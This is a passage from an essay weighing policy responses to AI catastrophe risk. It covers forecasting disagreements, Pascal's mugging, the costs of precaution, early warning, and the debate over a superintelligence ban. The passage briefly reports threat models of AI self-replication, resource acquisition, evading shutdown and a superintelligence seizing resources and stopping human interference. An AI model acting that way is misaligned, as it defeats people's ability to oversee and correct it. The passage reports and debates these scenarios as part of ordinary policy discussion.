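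Their conclusion that nobody could detect the exaggeration goes too far, because a grader could look only at the 1% forecasts. If those forecasts were accurate and the events independent, about five in 500 should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The greater difficulty is that skill at judging rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

Their argument about legitimacy is harder to answer. Governments owe people a justification for restricting what they may do, and a forecaster's estimate of 3% doesn't provide one. Officials also interpret such numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

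Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities are useful to policymakers because they make forecasters accountable, and that they can complement scenarios and other qualitative work. Karger, research director of the institute that ran the tournament, adds that policymakers already rely on forecasts without stating them. A government that rejects the $100 billion programme is acting as if p is below 0.125%, r is smaller than its supporters think, or a life is worth less than $1 million. If it writes its assumptions down, other people can at least challenge them.

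Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than one number. A die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 17%. As many as four could have one, so the "plausibility" is 67%. Someone who judges by the three visible sides would call the probability 33%. For AI, a 25% probability of catastrophe could come from an expert with strong evidence for and against it, or from one who knows almost nothing. In Lohn's example of an expert who knows almost nothing, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%.

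This separates ignorance from evidence, but it doesn't settle what a government should do. A government that puts 0.1% into the rule would calculate 8 million expected deaths, while 99.7% would give nearly 8 billion. Lohn acknowledges that the new numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that very high plausibility might lead to more aggressive policies.

### Pascal's mugging

The rule gives absurd results if L can grow without limit. In a story by philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward. If Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in a trillion, an offer of 100 trillion times the wallet's contents has an expected value of 100 wallets, so under the rule he should hand over his wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has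 done more than almost anyone to spread fear of AI, had earlier named this problem "Pascal's mugging".

Something similar happens when people count everyone who might ever be born as part of the loss from extinction. Suppose that is 10¹⁶ people. A precaution that removed a hundredth of a one-in-a-billion risk would be worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 100,000 lives

Almost any invented danger would pass this test. So would the danger of taking the precaution, because there is surely also a one-in-a-billion chance that it leads to extinction, perhaps by delaying a technology that would have saved us. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint using Pascal's original wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs everything else, and say this kind of thinking strongly influences people in AI safety.

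The case for precaution doesn't need numbers like these. A 0.38% chance is of the same order as an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and few people would call wearing a seat belt a case of Pascal's mugging. The $100 billion programme also passed the test with only eight billion lives counted. A policy that can be justified only by adding trillions of future people has a much weaker case, particularly if p is well below 0.1%. Karger says nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, so multiplying such a small probability by trillions of lives mostly magnifies the noise in the forecast.

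### What precaution costs

Critics are right that supporters of drastic measures often leave out C. Suppose a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would remove the whole risk. At $1 million a life, the ban would be worth $30 trillion by the superforecasters' estimate and $240 trillion by the experts'. If it cost the world $1 trillion a year in lost benefits until 2100, or about $74 trillion in total, the eightfold disagreement here would determine whether the ban was worthwhile. Those benefits might include lives saved, because better AI could find treatments sooner.

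Precaution can also concentrate power. Ball argues that if only an approved group may study the most capable AI, that group has a monopoly, and perhaps becomes a worldwide government cartel. Summarizing another interview with Ball, Wiblin describes how early regulation could address the wrong problem through the wrong institutions. For example, a government that worries about rogue AI might restrict open models, even though open models could have helped prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful.

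False alarms make people less likely to trust later warnings. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz says opponents have for years used the 2023 letter calling for a pause to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. In the rule, a false alarm lowers r for the next precaution because fewer people will cooperate with it.

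Even a precaution that works as planned may not reduce the risk. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objects that people who want to slow AI down can't explain why going slower would lead to wiser decisions. One reader replies that the purpose of slowing down is to gain time for technical work on keeping AI under control, which accumulates in a way that political progress often doesn't. But the same reader doubts that even a hundred years would be enough.

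### Acting before anyone is certain

These drawbacks are a reason to start with measures that are cheap, useful in many futures and easy to reverse. Unlike extinction, a government's decision to fund inspectors can be reversed, since it can dismiss them if they turn out to have little to inspect.

Early warning is the best example. If evaluators noticed a real danger in time in half of all cases, and governments then stopped the project, early warning would remove half of the risk, and the world would bear the losses from a halt only after an alarm. Some warnings would also persuade sceptics. The sceptical group in the follow-up study said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Precautions would then be worth ten times as much to them, but they gave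 such a finding only about a 1% chance by 2030.

People who disagree about p can agree on much of this. Removing a hundredth of the risk would be worth $8 billion even at Ball's improvised 0.01%, and Ball supported SB 53, California's law on safety plans. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a goal of policy, and elsewhere they recommend measures that help even if the risk is negligible. Yoshua Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, that "nobody has a crystal ball" and that governments should invest in reducing the uncertainty while avoiding the catastrophic cases. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a similar strategy from the research organisation RAND, which wants the United States to fund regulatory expertise, ways to verify international agreements and emergency plans now, to keep its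 options open.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase extinction risk. One of their readers objected that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Waiting for certainty can be a serious mistake when the only conclusive evidence would be the disaster itself. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, argues against neglecting risks because they are speculative or not yet immediate. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, used thalidomide as an example in his debate with Ball, saying it had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. It actually harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide.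 The true history supports his argument better, because very few of those babies were in the United States, where a regulator had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety.

### Direction, speed and scale

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, so the speed and scale of change in AI matter as well as its direction, a distinction Williams drew in November 2026. Believers in imminent superintelligence expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, surpass people at nearly every mental task soon afterwards, and then transform the world. A sceptic can agree that AI is heading towards all three and still expect the research to speed up less, the resulting AI to be more uneven, and society to change over decades.

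Williams is sceptical partly because he thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he finds none of the sceptical arguments decisive, and he thinks collective decisions should give heavy weight to the chance that the believers are right.

The follow-up study fits this distinction well. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 250 times the sceptics', yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields. Much of their disagreement was about speed. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity, and the sceptics gave 30%.

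Different choices depend on each part of the forecast:

| Part of the forecast | Choices that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Direction | Whether to train evaluators, fund research on controlling AI and build up regulators at all |
| Speed | Whether to do so now, and whether governments can safely wait for warning signs |
| Scale | Whether to accept very large costs, such as those of a worldwide ban |

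Someone who accepts only the direction of the forecast, not its speed, already has a reason to fund preparations that take years, such as training inspectors. A slowdown is harder to justify without a view on speed. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Dario Amodei called on the leading laboratories in September 2026 to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the idea, and the White House opposed it. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that safety debates should focus so much on whether AI will suddenly improve itself. The direction alone gives that doubt some support, because AI that improves gradually can still become dangerous.

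### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that disaster is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, not a small chance. Developers train AI systems without specifying or fully understanding what goes on inside them, so a system may end up with aims that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such aims would have reason to take resources people need and to stop people from interfering. Humanity would lose the conflict and have no second attempt at getting the training right. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt.

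If they are right, there is no need to weigh p carefully. But critics dispute each step, and Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, considers the book's thesis "extremely incorrect". An argument from theory can't support the certainty of the title. Still, a reader who gives each of four such steps only a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 6%, twice the experts' median and enough to justify a great deal of precaution.

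In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories and calls the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Soares also supported the statement, although he would have worded it differently.

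Ball's main objection is that a law would have to define superintelligence. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system may outperform everyone at law and programming, and speed up many sciences, without threatening humanity. He fears a ban would cover that system. He also doubts that researchers can find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it.

Tegmark replies that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a powerful system's harms are acceptably small, as drug companies must, and deny approval to any company that couldn't show it would keep its system under control. Ball answers that aviation regulators check a plane's many parts against detailed standards rather than asking for proof that it won't crash, and that nobody has comparable standards for AI.

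Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reads it as a declaration of principle that does not restrict ordinary AI. He adds that critics who think superintelligence is far away should expect a sensible version of the ban to have few downsides for years. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls the statement an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Alexander defended this kind of vagueness, arguing that people can agree on a goal before they work out a plan.

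Drug laws let companies develop a medicine and test it on a few volunteers before they may sell it, whereas the statement would prohibit development itself. A system of staged permits could answer much of Ball's objection if each stage were safe enough to test, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI may already be dangerous at the first stage where testing it would reveal anything useful. A ban by one country would also remove little of the risk if companies elsewhere continued development.
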